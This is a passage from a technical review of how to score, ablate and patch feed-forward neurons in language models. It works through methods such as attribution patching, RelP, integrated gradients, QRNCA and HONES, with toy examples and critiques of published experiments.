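Ranking by the length of the output weights puts the silent neuron first. Only the last two scores show that neuron 2 opposes the answer. These two scores also rank neurons 1 and 2 differently. Neuron 1 changes the margin more than neuron 2 does, but it changes the log probability much less, because "Paris" was already ahead and its log probability could rise only a little.

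The logarithm also matters in practice. Yu and Ananiadou moved the last-token stream of Llama-7B from its initial to its final value in 60 equal steps. The log probability of the answer rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, while the plain probability did so only over the last 20. As a result, they found neurons only in layers 23 to 31 when they based the score on plain probability, but from layer 17 upwards when they used log probability.

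They compared eight such scores by setting the parameters of each score's top ten feed-forward neurons to zero for each sentence. Removing the neurons ranked highest by rise in log probability reduced the answer's probability the most, from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent in GPT-2 large and from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-7B. Activation size was of little use alone, but it did well after they divided it by the answer's rank among the tokens that the neuron's output weights favour. Activation size is therefore informative when the score also includes the direction in which the neuron writes. They did not compare any gradient-based or causal scores, which they list as a limitation.

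Scoring r as if it were the final residual stream is reasonable near the output but much less so in early layers, where neurons mostly write information that later layers use. Yu and Ananiadou therefore use a separate method for query neurons.

### Activation difference times gradient

A gradient takes account of all the paths from a neuron to the output, including those through later layers. The basic gradient score is:

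A_i = (z_i(x) − z_i(x′)) × ∂M/∂z_i

M is the output of interest, usually the logit margin, and x′ is a second prompt with a different answer. This score is commonly called attribution patching because it estimates the effect of copying the neuron's value from the run on x′ into the run on x. Computing it takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass.

The second prompt filters out neurons unrelated to the choice between the two answers. For example, Arora and colleagues pair "The parents", which takes the verb "are", with "The parent", which takes "is". A neuron that promotes verbs in general has about the same value on both prompts, so its score is close to zero. If no suitable second prompt exists, one can replace z_i(x′) with zero, which makes the score activation times gradient, but the general neurons then return to the ranking.

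Sato and Takagi use the same quantities as two successive filters instead of combining them into one product. They erase an object from a photograph and keep the neurons whose values at the image tokens change by more than a threshold. From these, they keep the neurons for which activation times gradient is also large. A neuron has to pass both tests, whereas in a product a very large change in activation can make up for a small gradient. The method works only if the model names the object in the original image and stops naming it after the erasure. They tested it on just 90 samples from one model, MiniGPT-4.

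The main fault of these scores is that they use a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, to estimate the effect of switching off a neuron, which is a large change. In the full toy model, "Paris" leads by 2 and has a probability of 0.88. The probability curve is fairly flat there, so activation times gradient gives neuron 1 a score of 0.42. But setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability to 0.12, a drop of 0.76. Using the margin as M removes this error in the example because the margin is linear in the neuron's value. In a deep network, even the margin is subject to the same kind of error because there are nonlinear steps between the neuron and the output.

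### RelP

RelP keeps the single backward pass but changes how it computes the gradient. Arora and colleagues, who developed it at the same time as another group, replace each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input:

RelP_i = (z_i(x) − z_i(x′)) × ∂M_lin/∂z_i

M_lin is the output of this linear replacement. The forward pass stays the same, so the neurons keep the values they have in the real model. In the backward pass, three quantities count as constants:

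- the root mean square by which normalisation divides the stream;
- the factor σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) in SiLU(t) = t × σ(t);
- the attention weights, which set how much each position takes from the others.

SiLU is an example of why this can help. Its minimum value is −0.28, near t = −1.28, where its slope is zero. If the input to a later neuron's gate is −1.28, an ordinary gradient gives no credit through that gate to the earlier neurons that contributed to it. RelP holds σ(t) at 0.22 and treats SiLU as multiplication by 0.22. Since −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the credit passed back adds up to SiLU's true output.

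Gated layers require one more correction because each neuron's value is the product of two factors computed from the same input. If the gate factor is 3.93 and the other factor is 2, the neuron's value is 7.86. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 7.86 for each, so the two contributions add up to 15.72, twice the correct total. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such factors.

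For a neuron in the last feed-forward layer, the RelP score with a zero baseline is the neuron's direct contribution divided by the scale of the final stream. For neurons in earlier layers, the score also includes their effects through later components. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on choosing between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that it picked out a sufficient set of neurons more efficiently than integrated gradients, with one backward pass instead of ten.

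The constants can also make RelP's scores wrong. A neuron may affect the answer by changing which tokens a later attention head attends to. RelP's scores omit this effect because the replacement model holds attention weights fixed. They also omit how removing a neuron rescales everything else in the stream.

### Integrated gradients and agreement across prompts

Integrated gradients corrects for a flat curve by taking the gradient at many points along it. Dai and colleagues start with the neuron at zero, raise it to its actual value z̄_i, and add up the gradients on the way. With P as the probability of the correct answer, the score is:

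Attr_i = z̄_i ∫₀¹ [∂P/∂z_i at z_i = α z̄_i] dα ≈ (z̄_i / m) Σ_k [∂P/∂z_i at z_i = (k/m) z̄_i]

The sum runs over k from 1 to m, and "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" uses m = 20. In BERT, the paper measures the neurons at the blank because the model predicts the answer there. In the toy model, the integral gives neuron 1 its full contribution of 0.76, while activation times gradient gives it less.

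Integrated gradients scores neuron i by scaling its activation from zero to its original value, z̄_i, and integrating the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. If only neuron i changes, the integral equals the probability with the neuron at z̄_i minus the probability with it at zero, which one could also get by ablating the neuron in a single extra forward pass. Integration saves computation only if the software scales many neurons together and divides the total change among them. Dai and colleagues report that scoring takes 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so scaling each one separately in 20 steps would take more than 6.6 million gradient evaluations for those nine prompts. They therefore almost certainly scaled many neurons at once, although their formula describes scaling one. In that case, the scores are shares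 of a joint effect and may differ from the effect of ablating each neuron alone.

Dai and colleagues also filter the results across prompts. A neuron can score highly on one prompt because of its wording or grammar, and such neurons should drop out when the wording changes. For each fact they therefore:

1. write several prompts with different wordings;
2. keep, for each prompt, the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score;
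3. retain only the neurons that pass on more than a certain share of the prompts.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" keeps only the neurons that score highly on a minimum share of the prompts for a fact. It starts with a share of 70 per cent and adjusts it for each relation, in steps of 5 points, until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. The final average of 4.13 therefore reflects these settings and is not evidence that a fact depends on about four neurons. The filter is useful with any of the other scores, provided the prompts differ by more than a word or two.

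### QRNCA for long answers

All the scores so far work best when the answer is one token. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) convert questions with longer answers into multiple-choice questions. In their method, QRNCA (Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution), they add wrong answers from the same subject and instruct the model to reply with only the letter of the correct option. They use three prompt templates and shuffle the options so that no answer always has the same letter.

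QRNCA then computes integrated gradients with 16 steps, adds up each neuron's scores over the templates, and divides by the total for all neurons. In a gated layer, it scales the up-projection reading and leaves the gate alone. Neurons with more than 0.2 times the highest score form the query's cluster. The final score discounts neurons that occur in many clusters:

score_i = na_i × log(|C| / (n_i + 1))

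Here na_i is the normalised attribution, |C| is the number of queries, and n_i is the number of clusters that contain neuron i. Search engines use a similar formula to give less weight to common words. With 552 queries, a neuron in five clusters gets a weight of 4.5, while one in 150 clusters gets 1.3. Chen and colleagues also remove any neuron that appears in more than 30 per cent of the clusters. In Llama-2-7B, the output weights of these common neurons favoured words such as "and", punctuation marks, and the option letters "B" and "C".

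Removing them solves part of the problem with the multiple-choice format. But a model can choose the right letter without using the neurons that would help it write the full answer, and QRNCA cannot find those neurons.

The test divides the effect of changing the neurons on their own queries by the effect on queries from other fields. On questions from six school subjects, suppressing QRNCA's neurons gave a ratio of 5.6, or 1.1 without the discount for common clusters. Neurons chosen by activation size, or by Dai and colleagues' score adapted to multiple choice, had a ratio of 1.0, so they affected other subjects as much as the right one. The gap is large, but the comparison favours QRNCA because the discount selects for rarity across queries, which raises the ratio. QRNCA is also slow, at about 120 seconds per query, and it needs a collection of other queries to compare with.

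### HONES: how far a neuron depends on the task's attention heads

HONES combines a neuron's direct contribution to the answer with a test of where its input comes from. Wang and colleagues reason that a neuron is important for a task if its contribution falls when they disturb the attention heads that the task depends on. Their method has four steps.

1. Find the critical heads. For each attention head h, replace its output with the average output of the other heads in the same layer. Measure how much the model's score on the task falls, and average this over the examples to get S(h). Wang and colleagues prefer this replacement to setting the head to zero because it leaves later layers with more normal input. They keep the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since masking further heads added little damage.
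2. Run the undisturbed model and compute each neuron's direct contribution c_i at the last token. The answer vector u combines all the answer's tokens, as described in the previous section, and has length one.
3. Disturb the critical heads one at a time, in the same way as in step 1, and compute the contribution again. Call it c_i^(h). The drop is c_i − c_i^(h), or zero if the contribution rises.
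4. Average the drops over examples and weight them by the importance of each head:

I_i = Σ_h w_h × average of max(0, c_i − c_i^(h)), with w_h = S(h) / Σ_h′ S(h′)

The method ranks neurons from all layers together by I_i and keeps the top 1 per cent.

For example, suppose there are two critical heads with weights 0.75 and 0.25. Neuron A contributes 4 in the normal run, 1 when the first head is disabled, and 5 when the second head is disabled. Its drops are 3 and 0, so its score is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25. Neuron B contributes 6 in every run and scores zero. A ranking by direct contribution would put B first, even though only A's contribution depends on the critical heads. B promotes the answer regardless of what those heads supply, as a neuron that always promotes "yes" might.

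The formula has two consequences that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. Disturbing a head cannot change any neuron in an earlier layer, so HONES finds neurons that use the critical heads' output but misses those that helped produce it, including many of Yu and Ananiadou's query neurons. The formula also measures only how much a contribution drops, not whether it is positive or negative. A neuron that contributes −1 normally and −4 when a head is disturbed has a drop of 3, so it can rank highly even though its direct effect counts against the answer.

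HONES uses only forward passes. On visual question answering with LLaVA, Wang and colleagues timed it at 8.30 seconds per example, compared with 46.50 for QRNCA and 82.40 for a method that patches groups of neurons. The 8.30 seconds is plausible for one normal run and 30 disturbed ones, but it probably leaves out the search for critical heads, which takes one run for each of about a thousand heads.

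### The masking comparison

Wang and colleagues tested HONES on 12,000 photographs, each with material for four tasks: answering a question about the image, reading text in it, writing a caption, and finding the right caption among 50. They used 7,000 images to rank the neurons and 3,000 others for the test. They ablated the top 1 per cent of neurons (about 3,500 in LLaVA) by masking them, and measured the drop in performance as a percentage of its original level. The table gives the average drop over the four tasks.

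| Ranking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.38 | 21.91 |
| Mean activation | 8.89 | 12.02 |
| Activation probability | 7.72 | 7.53 |
| HONES with random heads | 6.88 | 11.56 |
| HONES without heads | 5.33 | 8.21 |
| Activation entropy | 3.61 | 0.51 |
| Random neurons | 1.21 | 1.97 |

The drop for HONES varied a lot between tasks. On LLaVA, it was 27.30 per cent for question answering and 7.43 per cent for finding captions. Most of the advantage comes from the choice of heads, since using random heads was not much better than using none. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, the average drop was 19.31 per cent for HONES and 9.16 per cent for mean activation, the next best method.

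Mean activation did surprisingly well, given that Dai and colleagues and Yu and Ananiadou found it almost useless. However, they removed only about four and ten neurons, respectively. Masking thousands of the most active neurons may damage the model in general and so lower its performance on any task. Some of the drop for HONES could also come from general damage. The comparison with random neurons does not rule this out, because most neurons chosen at random are unimportant.

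Wang and colleagues compared HONES with answer-based scores only on visual question answering, because its short answers suit methods that work with single tokens. On LLaVA, accuracy fell by 27.30 per cent with HONES, 20.80 with QRNCA, 18.00 with group patching, 16.50 with Yu and Ananiadou's method and 7.40 with direct logit attribution (another name for the direct contribution). On Qwen, it fell by 36.50 per cent with HONES, 24.50 with QRNCA and 9.80 with direct logit attribution. The results support Yu and Ananiadou's claim that their score improves on the direct contribution. The comparison is less fair to QRNCA, which normally returns about a dozen neurons for one question but here had to supply thousands for a whole task.

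The published numbers also show signs of errors. For reading text, the drop for each of the three activation scores is exactly the same on LLaVA as on Qwen (10.40, 15.50 and −1.87 per cent). Two different models are unlikely to agree to two decimals three times, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake, which makes the averages for these scores uncertain. A table of results on other datasets also repeats the four Qwen figures for HONES, although those experiments masked smaller groups of neurons. HONES's lead on question answering does not depend on the doubtful numbers, but Wang and colleagues ran all the competing methods as well as their own, so the size of the lead needs independent confirmation.

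### Choosing a score

The choice depends mainly on the kind of answer and on which neurons one hopes to find.

| Aim | Suitable score | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| See which late neurons write a one-token answer | Direct contribution to the margin, or rise in log probability | One forward pass and the correct answer; the margin also needs an alternative |
| Find neurons at any depth that separate two answers | RelP | One backward pass, and preferably a matched second prompt |
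| Find neurons for a fact regardless of wording | Integrated gradients with filtering | Several different prompts and 10 to 20 backward passes for each |
| Study answers of a sentence or more | QRNCA | Plausible wrong answers and many other queries |
| Compare several tasks in one model | HONES | Labelled examples, a measure of performance for each task, and a search over all heads |

For most questions about a single choice between two tokens, RelP is a good default because it takes little more compute than the direct contribution and also covers earlier layers. If attention patterns are likely to matter, RelP is worth checking against integrated gradients, which lets the attention weights change. Activation statistics are a last resort for cases with no usable answer, and they show only which neurons are highly active.

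It is best to rank neurons by signed score, because sorting by absolute value mixes neurons that favor the answer with neurons that work against it, and ablating both together can leave the answer almost unchanged. In the toy model, removing neuron 1 alone lowers the margin from 2 to −2, but removing neurons 1 and 2 together lowers it only to 1. Comparisons between two scores should use the same number of neurons, the same token position and the same form of ablation. A few hundred top-ranked neurons are few enough to ablate one by one, which replaces their estimated effects with measured ones.

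## How to test whether the ranked neurons cause the answer

A ranking predicts which neurons an answer depends on. To test the prediction, researchers change the values of the top-ranked neurons while the model runs and measure the effect on the answer. The result depends on the replacement values. Changing even neurons that contain no information about the question can have a large effect.

### Four ways to replace a neuron's value

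Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses four interventions:

1. Zero ablation sets each chosen neuron to zero.
2. Mean ablation sets each one to its average value over a separate set of prompts.
3. Resampling gives each one the value it takes on a different prompt.
4. Patching gives each one the value it takes on a particular source prompt, such as a question with a different answer.

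After the change, the rest of the model runs as usual. Resampling and patching are the same operation and differ only in why the researcher chose the other prompt.

The toy model with "Paris" and "Rome" shows how much the choice matters. In the normal run, neuron 1 has the value z₁ = 2. If everything else stays fixed, the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is 2z₁ − 2, which is 2 in that run. There are two cases to compare. In the first, neuron 1 is close to 2 on every prompt, whatever the answer. In the second, it is 2 on prompts about France and 0 on prompts about Italy, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common.

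| Value written into neuron 1 | Margin if the neuron is always near 2 | Margin if it is 2 for France and 0 for Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 2 | 2 |
| Zero | −2 | −2 |
| Its mean over all prompts | about 2 | 0 |
| Its value on another prompt about France | about 2 | 2 |
| Its value on a prompt about Italy | about 2 | −2 |

Zero ablation flips the answer to "Rome" in both cases, so it does not distinguish the two. A neuron that is always near 2 acts like a constant term in the layer, adding nearly the same vector on every prompt. The correct answer depends on it, but it cannot be what distinguishes France from Italy. Detecting this requires the neuron's values on other prompts.

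The other replacements have weaknesses too. A mean can be a value the neuron never takes, like the 1 between 0 and 2 in the second case, and it depends on which prompts are averaged. Yavuz at first averaged over the test questions themselves, then switched to a separate set, because an average that includes the target question keeps part of what the ablation should remove. Resampling uses only values that occur, but it adds information about the wrong question as well as removing information about the right one, and either can cause a large effect.

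Ablation mainly tests necessity, because if the answer disappears without a set of neurons, the model needed them. Patching mainly tests sufficiency. If copying a few neurons' values is enough to produce the source prompt's answer, those neurons can redirect the model by themselves, given everything else it computed on the target prompt. A stricter sufficiency test keeps the chosen neurons at their normal values and ablates all the others.

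A neuron can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the margin and the rest of the model subtracts 2, so the margin is 4. Ablating either neuron alone leaves a margin of 1, so the answer stays the same, but ablating both lowers the margin to −2 and changes the answer. Ablating them only one at a time would suggest that the answer depends on neither.

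### Suppressing and amplifying knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues set the early standard for this kind of evidence by suppressing and amplifying the knowledge neurons they had found in BERT, about four for each fact. They tested 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as a country's capital or a product's developer. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31.17 per cent. For comparison, they did the same to the most active neurons. Doubling those neurons' values lowered the probability by 1.27 per cent, and setting them to zero had almost no effect on average, though it raised the probability for the developer relation.

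The amplification result is useful because damaging a model rarely makes the right answer more likely. But the result could also come from a neuron that boosts every answer of a certain kind. In the toy model, doubling neuron 1 raises the margin from 2 to 6 whether or not its value is related to France.

Another of their measurements is evidence against that explanation. The knowledge neurons had an average value of 0.485 on web texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out. The average was 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject and −0.018 on random texts. Since the neurons' usual value elsewhere seems to be close to zero, setting them to zero does much the same as mean ablation. However, individual neurons could still have large positive and negative values that cancel in the averages.

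The 29 per cent drop is relative, so an answer with a probability of 50 per cent would fall to about 35 per cent and could easily remain the model's first choice. Dai and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and note that more neurons would need to be changed for relations whose knowledge neurons are more widely distributed.

### The 18 "Lion King" neurons

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers can understand most single neurons directly, includes a test of this kind. In Yavuz's account, the model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. An attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model influence each other on one prompt, pointed to a group of 18 neurons. When the group is removed, the model answers "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" is 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random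 neurons are removed from the same layers.

The experiment shows that the group matters, but the published account omits why the group has 18 neurons, what value replaced their activations, and what smaller subsets do. Four of the neurons might have been enough, or a different four might have worked equally well.

Yavuz investigated such questions using his own groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models, because the 32-billion-parameter model did not fit in his available GPU memory. Each group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so he could test every subset instead of a sample.

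### Twelve neurons on questions about capitals

In his first study, Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capitals. Each question followed three worked examples and offered two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The margin was the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. He set each neuron in layers 14 and 21 to zero, one at a time. For each question, he then took the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by activation times gradient.

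The groups passed the usual checks. Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The effect of a larger subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects, and the subsets ranked in nearly the same order of strength when the questions were rephrased. Zeroing a group chosen from the first ten questions also lowered the margin on ten new questions by 24 per cent.

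Yavuz then replaced the 12 values with values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1 per cent at most. This held whether or not the other question had the same correct letter, and whether he used one question or the mean of several. The neurons behaved like the constant neuron in the toy example. Their values had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zeroing them therefore removed something the model uses on all these questions, and there was no sign that it removed anything about Paris.

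Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, both before and after Yavuz swapped the two options. Its value was nearly constant, so it can hardly have favoured the right letter directly, since a constant push towards "A" would hurt whenever B is right. More likely, later components depend on its output to compare the options or to answer in the required format, or removing it changes the scale of the final stream.

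The effect was also fairly small. In the pilot, no subset of the 12 lowered the margin by as much as half, so the model still ranked the right letter first every time.

### Twelve neurons on questions with two steps

In the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 chains of two facts. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model must find Simba and then Scar. The alternative answer is the intermediate one, Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge. The margin in this example is the logit of the first token of "Scar" minus that of the first token of "Simba".

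The three models in this study answered nearly all the single questions correctly, but only about half of the combined questions. Their typical mistake was to answer with the bridge. Yavuz kept the chains for which a model answered both single questions and the combined question correctly, with a margin of at least 1.

For each chain, he looked for neurons to patch from the first single question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into the combined one. He estimated the effect of every neuron in the relevant layers with attribution patching, measured the top 300 one by one, and assembled a group of 12 as before. The table shows the results of patching these groups at the last token. An answer "flips" when the bridge overtakes it.

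| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that flip when the 12 neurons are patched | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Generated texts that start with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers that flip with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
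| Median drop in margin, values from the matching question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Median drop in margin, values from a different chain | 85% | 92% | 85% |

Across the chains, patching lowered the answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1. After patching, for instance, Qwen3-1.7B gave the bridge, "France", as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. Yavuz also chose separate groups of neurons for zero ablation. Zeroing these lowered the answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the bridge's by only 2.7. With one such group zeroed, the same model answered "France" when asked where the painter of the *Mona Lisa* was born, which is neither the answer nor the bridge.

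The values patched in for the last row of the table come from the combined question of another chain, so they contain nothing about Simba. They still lowered the margin about half as much as the matching values did, which means some of the patching effect is disruption. Yavuz therefore does not claim that the groups encode only the bridge. The estimates are rough, with an interval for Qwen that runs from 2 to 140 per cent.

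Another reason for caution is that some of the selected neurons may do little more than write "Simba" into the residual stream, since the model is about to give that answer at the last token of the source question. Copying their values would then change the answer even if the model does not use them to get from Simba to Scar in a normal run.

Still, these groups were much more specific than those in the first study. Yavuz patched the neurons chosen for one chain on another chain, using values from that other chain's own first question, and the margin fell by only 9 to 18 per cent. On rephrasings of the original question, the subsets kept almost the same order of strength.

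### How much of the group is needed

A single neuron was enough to flip 8 of the 28 chains that the full group flipped. The *Lion King* chain needed 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. The effect grew smoothly with the number of neurons patched and depended on which ones they were. Patching several neurons together mostly had a somewhat smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

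In 17 of the 28 chains, subsets that shared no neurons could each flip the answer. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 chains with a clean margin (the margin before any intervention) below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 chains with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data and calls the result exploratory.

We would expect this pattern from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the clean margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If the clean margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must share at least two. A larger group might still contain separate sets. Whether a set of neurons looks unique therefore depends on the margin and how many candidates the researcher tested, as well as on the model.

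The evidence for the separate subsets also consists only of margins, because Yavuz did not check what text the model generates with them. He did check the text for four subsets of four neurons each on the *Lion King* chain in Qwen3-1.7B. The model generated "Simba" with each subset, but all four subsets contained the same two neurons.

The task may partly explain why small subsets are sufficient. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. In the two-step chains, the bridge was already a strong competitor, since the models often gave it by mistake, and patching promoted it directly. Making a model forget a fact it knows well is a different and probably harder task.

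Yavuz was the sole author of both studies and tested at most 11 chains per model, on models of no more than 1.7 billion parameters. He drew only one random group for each question. He intervened only at the last token, so he did not test neurons that retrieve a fact at earlier positions. In the second study, low numerical precision caused errors of up to 0.5 logits, which matters for a chain with a clean margin close to 1. These limits matter less for the main lesson of the first study, because one example is enough to show that neurons can pass a random-neuron test without any sign of content specific to the question.

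### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also make important neurons look unimportant because of self-repair, where other parts of the model compensate for the ablated part. In a well-known case, the Hydra effect, later layers compensate for an ablated layer. Yavuz notes that other researchers found backup attention heads that take over when the primary heads are removed.

We can build an extreme case by adding a second layer to the toy model, with one ReLU neuron that has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (2, 0). In the normal run, this neuron receives the stream (6, 4). The dot product is −2, so the neuron's value is zero and "Paris" keeps its lead of 2. If we zero neuron 1 in the first layer, the later neuron receives (2, 4). Its value is now 2, so it adds (4, 0) and the final stream is (6, 4) again.

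Ablating neuron 1 changes nothing, although it supplied the whole lead in the normal run. One way to detect its contribution is to repeat the ablation while holding the later neuron at its normal value of zero, which makes the margin fall from 2 to −2. The first ablation, in which the later neuron is free to respond, shows whether the model can do without neuron 1. The second shows what neuron 1 contributes directly. Reporting both results is useful because a large difference between them suggests that later components respond to the ablation.

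Ablating the two neurons together also reveals the effect, but single-neuron tests would never identify that pair, because neither neuron has an effect alone. In the second study, Yavuz looked for pairs of neurons whose joint effect differed clearly from the sum of their single effects, and found only 22 among 2,112. Backups could still be common, because he chose half of each group by the measured effects of single neurons and the rest by estimates of those effects, and both methods can miss backups. In the toy example, neuron 1 could enter a group because its estimated effect (activation times gradient) is 4. But the later neuron has a value of zero in the normal run, so its measured and estimated effects are both zero, and the pair would never be tested.

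### When the whole model breaks

The opposite error is to mistake general damage for damage to one fact or task. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal destroys a model's language ability. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked all units by how much their activations changed. They then set units to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose at least tenfold.

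Masking between 3 and 45 units was enough to disrupt each of 21 models. Masking three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B. The paper's abstract mistakenly links a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model. After masking, three models of about 70 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and factual questions.

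Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. A researcher who tried only this question could wrongly conclude that these three neurons store the capital of France. Comparing them with random neurons would not expose the mistake, since masking even a thousand random neurons did far less damage.

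The units in this study are probably not neurons as this report uses the term. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion of them in a 72-billion-parameter model, whereas the largest Llama 3 model has about 6.7 million feed-forward neurons. Most of the critical units belong to the down-projection, which suggests they are coordinates of the layer's output m rather than of z.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which is closer to ordinary zero ablation, Qin and colleagues masked units in the gate and up-projections. In a SwiGLU layer, a zero in either projection makes the neuron's value z_i zero. Masking the ten top-ranked units raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 17.9 to 73.6, and masking 1,000 raised it to 307. In the 3-billion-parameter version, masking ten units had little effect, but masking 1,000 raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498. Qin and colleagues call this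 degradation mild, and it is mild compared with a rise to more than a million, but a model whose perplexity has quadrupled would probably do worse on most tasks. Experiments that mask many neurons at once, such as the HONES test that masked about 3,500 in LLaVA, therefore need a measure of general damage.

The collapse also shows why single ablations can mislead. Masking all four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raised perplexity to almost 1.6 million, but masking any three raised it to no more than 25. In the two-step chains, by contrast, effects accumulated smoothly as more neurons were patched.

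### A checklist for ablation and patching

Before accepting that a set of neurons is critical for a fact or task, it is worth checking six things:

1. Use held-out data. Choose the neurons and their number on one set of prompts, then freeze the set and measure its effect on rephrasings and on new questions. Otherwise the effect will look larger than it is, because the selection favours neurons that happened to score well on the original prompts.
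2. Compare with random neurons from the same layers. Draw several random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer and replace their values in the same way. A further set of highly active neurons with low scores helps to separate the effect of the ranking from that of activation size.
3. Replace the neurons with values from prompts that match in format but differ in content. For a question about Paris, these could be other capital questions with the same layout. If zeroing has a large effect and this replacement has none, the neurons probably serve the format or the task in general.
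4. Report the clean margin, along with the changes in both logits that make it up. A shift of 2 logits flips an answer that leads by 1 but not one that leads by 8, so the number of flipped answers means little by itself.
5. Measure the effect for sets of different sizes. With a dozen neurons, one can test every subset. With more, one can add neurons in ranked order and also try random subsets of each size. A sudden jump is a reason to look for general collapse or for neurons that back each other up.
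6. Measure damage elsewhere. Under the same intervention, record the model's perplexity on ordinary text and its accuracy on several other tasks, including some with the same answer format. For a claim about one fact, include other facts about the same subject and other facts of the same kind.

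## Whether the neurons belong to the fact or task they were found on

Neurons can pass an ablation test and still have little to do with the fact they are supposed to store. Suppose that ablating a dozen neurons stops a model from completing "The official language of Brazil is" with "Portuguese". The neurons may respond only to that wording, promote the token "Portuguese" for any question, represent Brazil in general, or help the model complete short sentences on any subject. Yavuz's first study found neurons of roughly this last kind, since their values hardly changed from one question about capitals to the next.

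The claim under test is usually called the knowledge-neuron thesis, after Dai and colleagues. Its strong form holds that a handful of feed-forward neurons store each fact. If so, the same neurons should matter for every wording of a question about the fact and matter little for other questions, and changing them should change the answer.

### Different wordings of one fact

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether different wordings lead to the same neurons. (This is not the group that developed QRNCA.) They used 27,610 facts from 36 relations, each with several fill-in-the-blank wordings, and searched for the knowledge neurons of each wording separately. They did this with Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients and with two related methods. Each fact then got a consistency score:

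CS = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

If three wordings of a fact give the neuron sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, two of the seven neurons appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1.

| | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts, Dai and colleagues' method | 44% | 60% | 84% |
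| Facts inconsistent under all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Average score of inconsistent facts, Dai and colleagues' method | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Average score of the other facts, Dai and colleagues' method | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Even for the "consistent" facts, only about one in six of the neurons found in Llama-3-8B turned up for more than one wording of the same fact.

Chen and colleagues also ran Welch's t-test, which checks whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. For Llama-3-8B, they report t = 123 and a p-value below one in a million, and conclude that the two kinds of fact are clearly distinct. But they split the facts into groups by consistency score and then compared the groups on that same score, so they were bound to find a difference. If we gave 27,610 facts random numbers between 0 and 1 and split them at 0.5, the same test would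 give a t of about 288, which is higher than any value in the paper. The test is therefore no evidence for two kinds of fact, though the low scores still need an explanation.

The search method may be part of the explanation. All the wordings of a fact have the same answer, so even neurons that only promote the answer token should recur across them. An average score of 0.03 suggests that many neurons pass the threshold on one wording and just miss it on another. Chen and colleagues' score also counts neurons that Dai and colleagues would remove by filtering across prompts.

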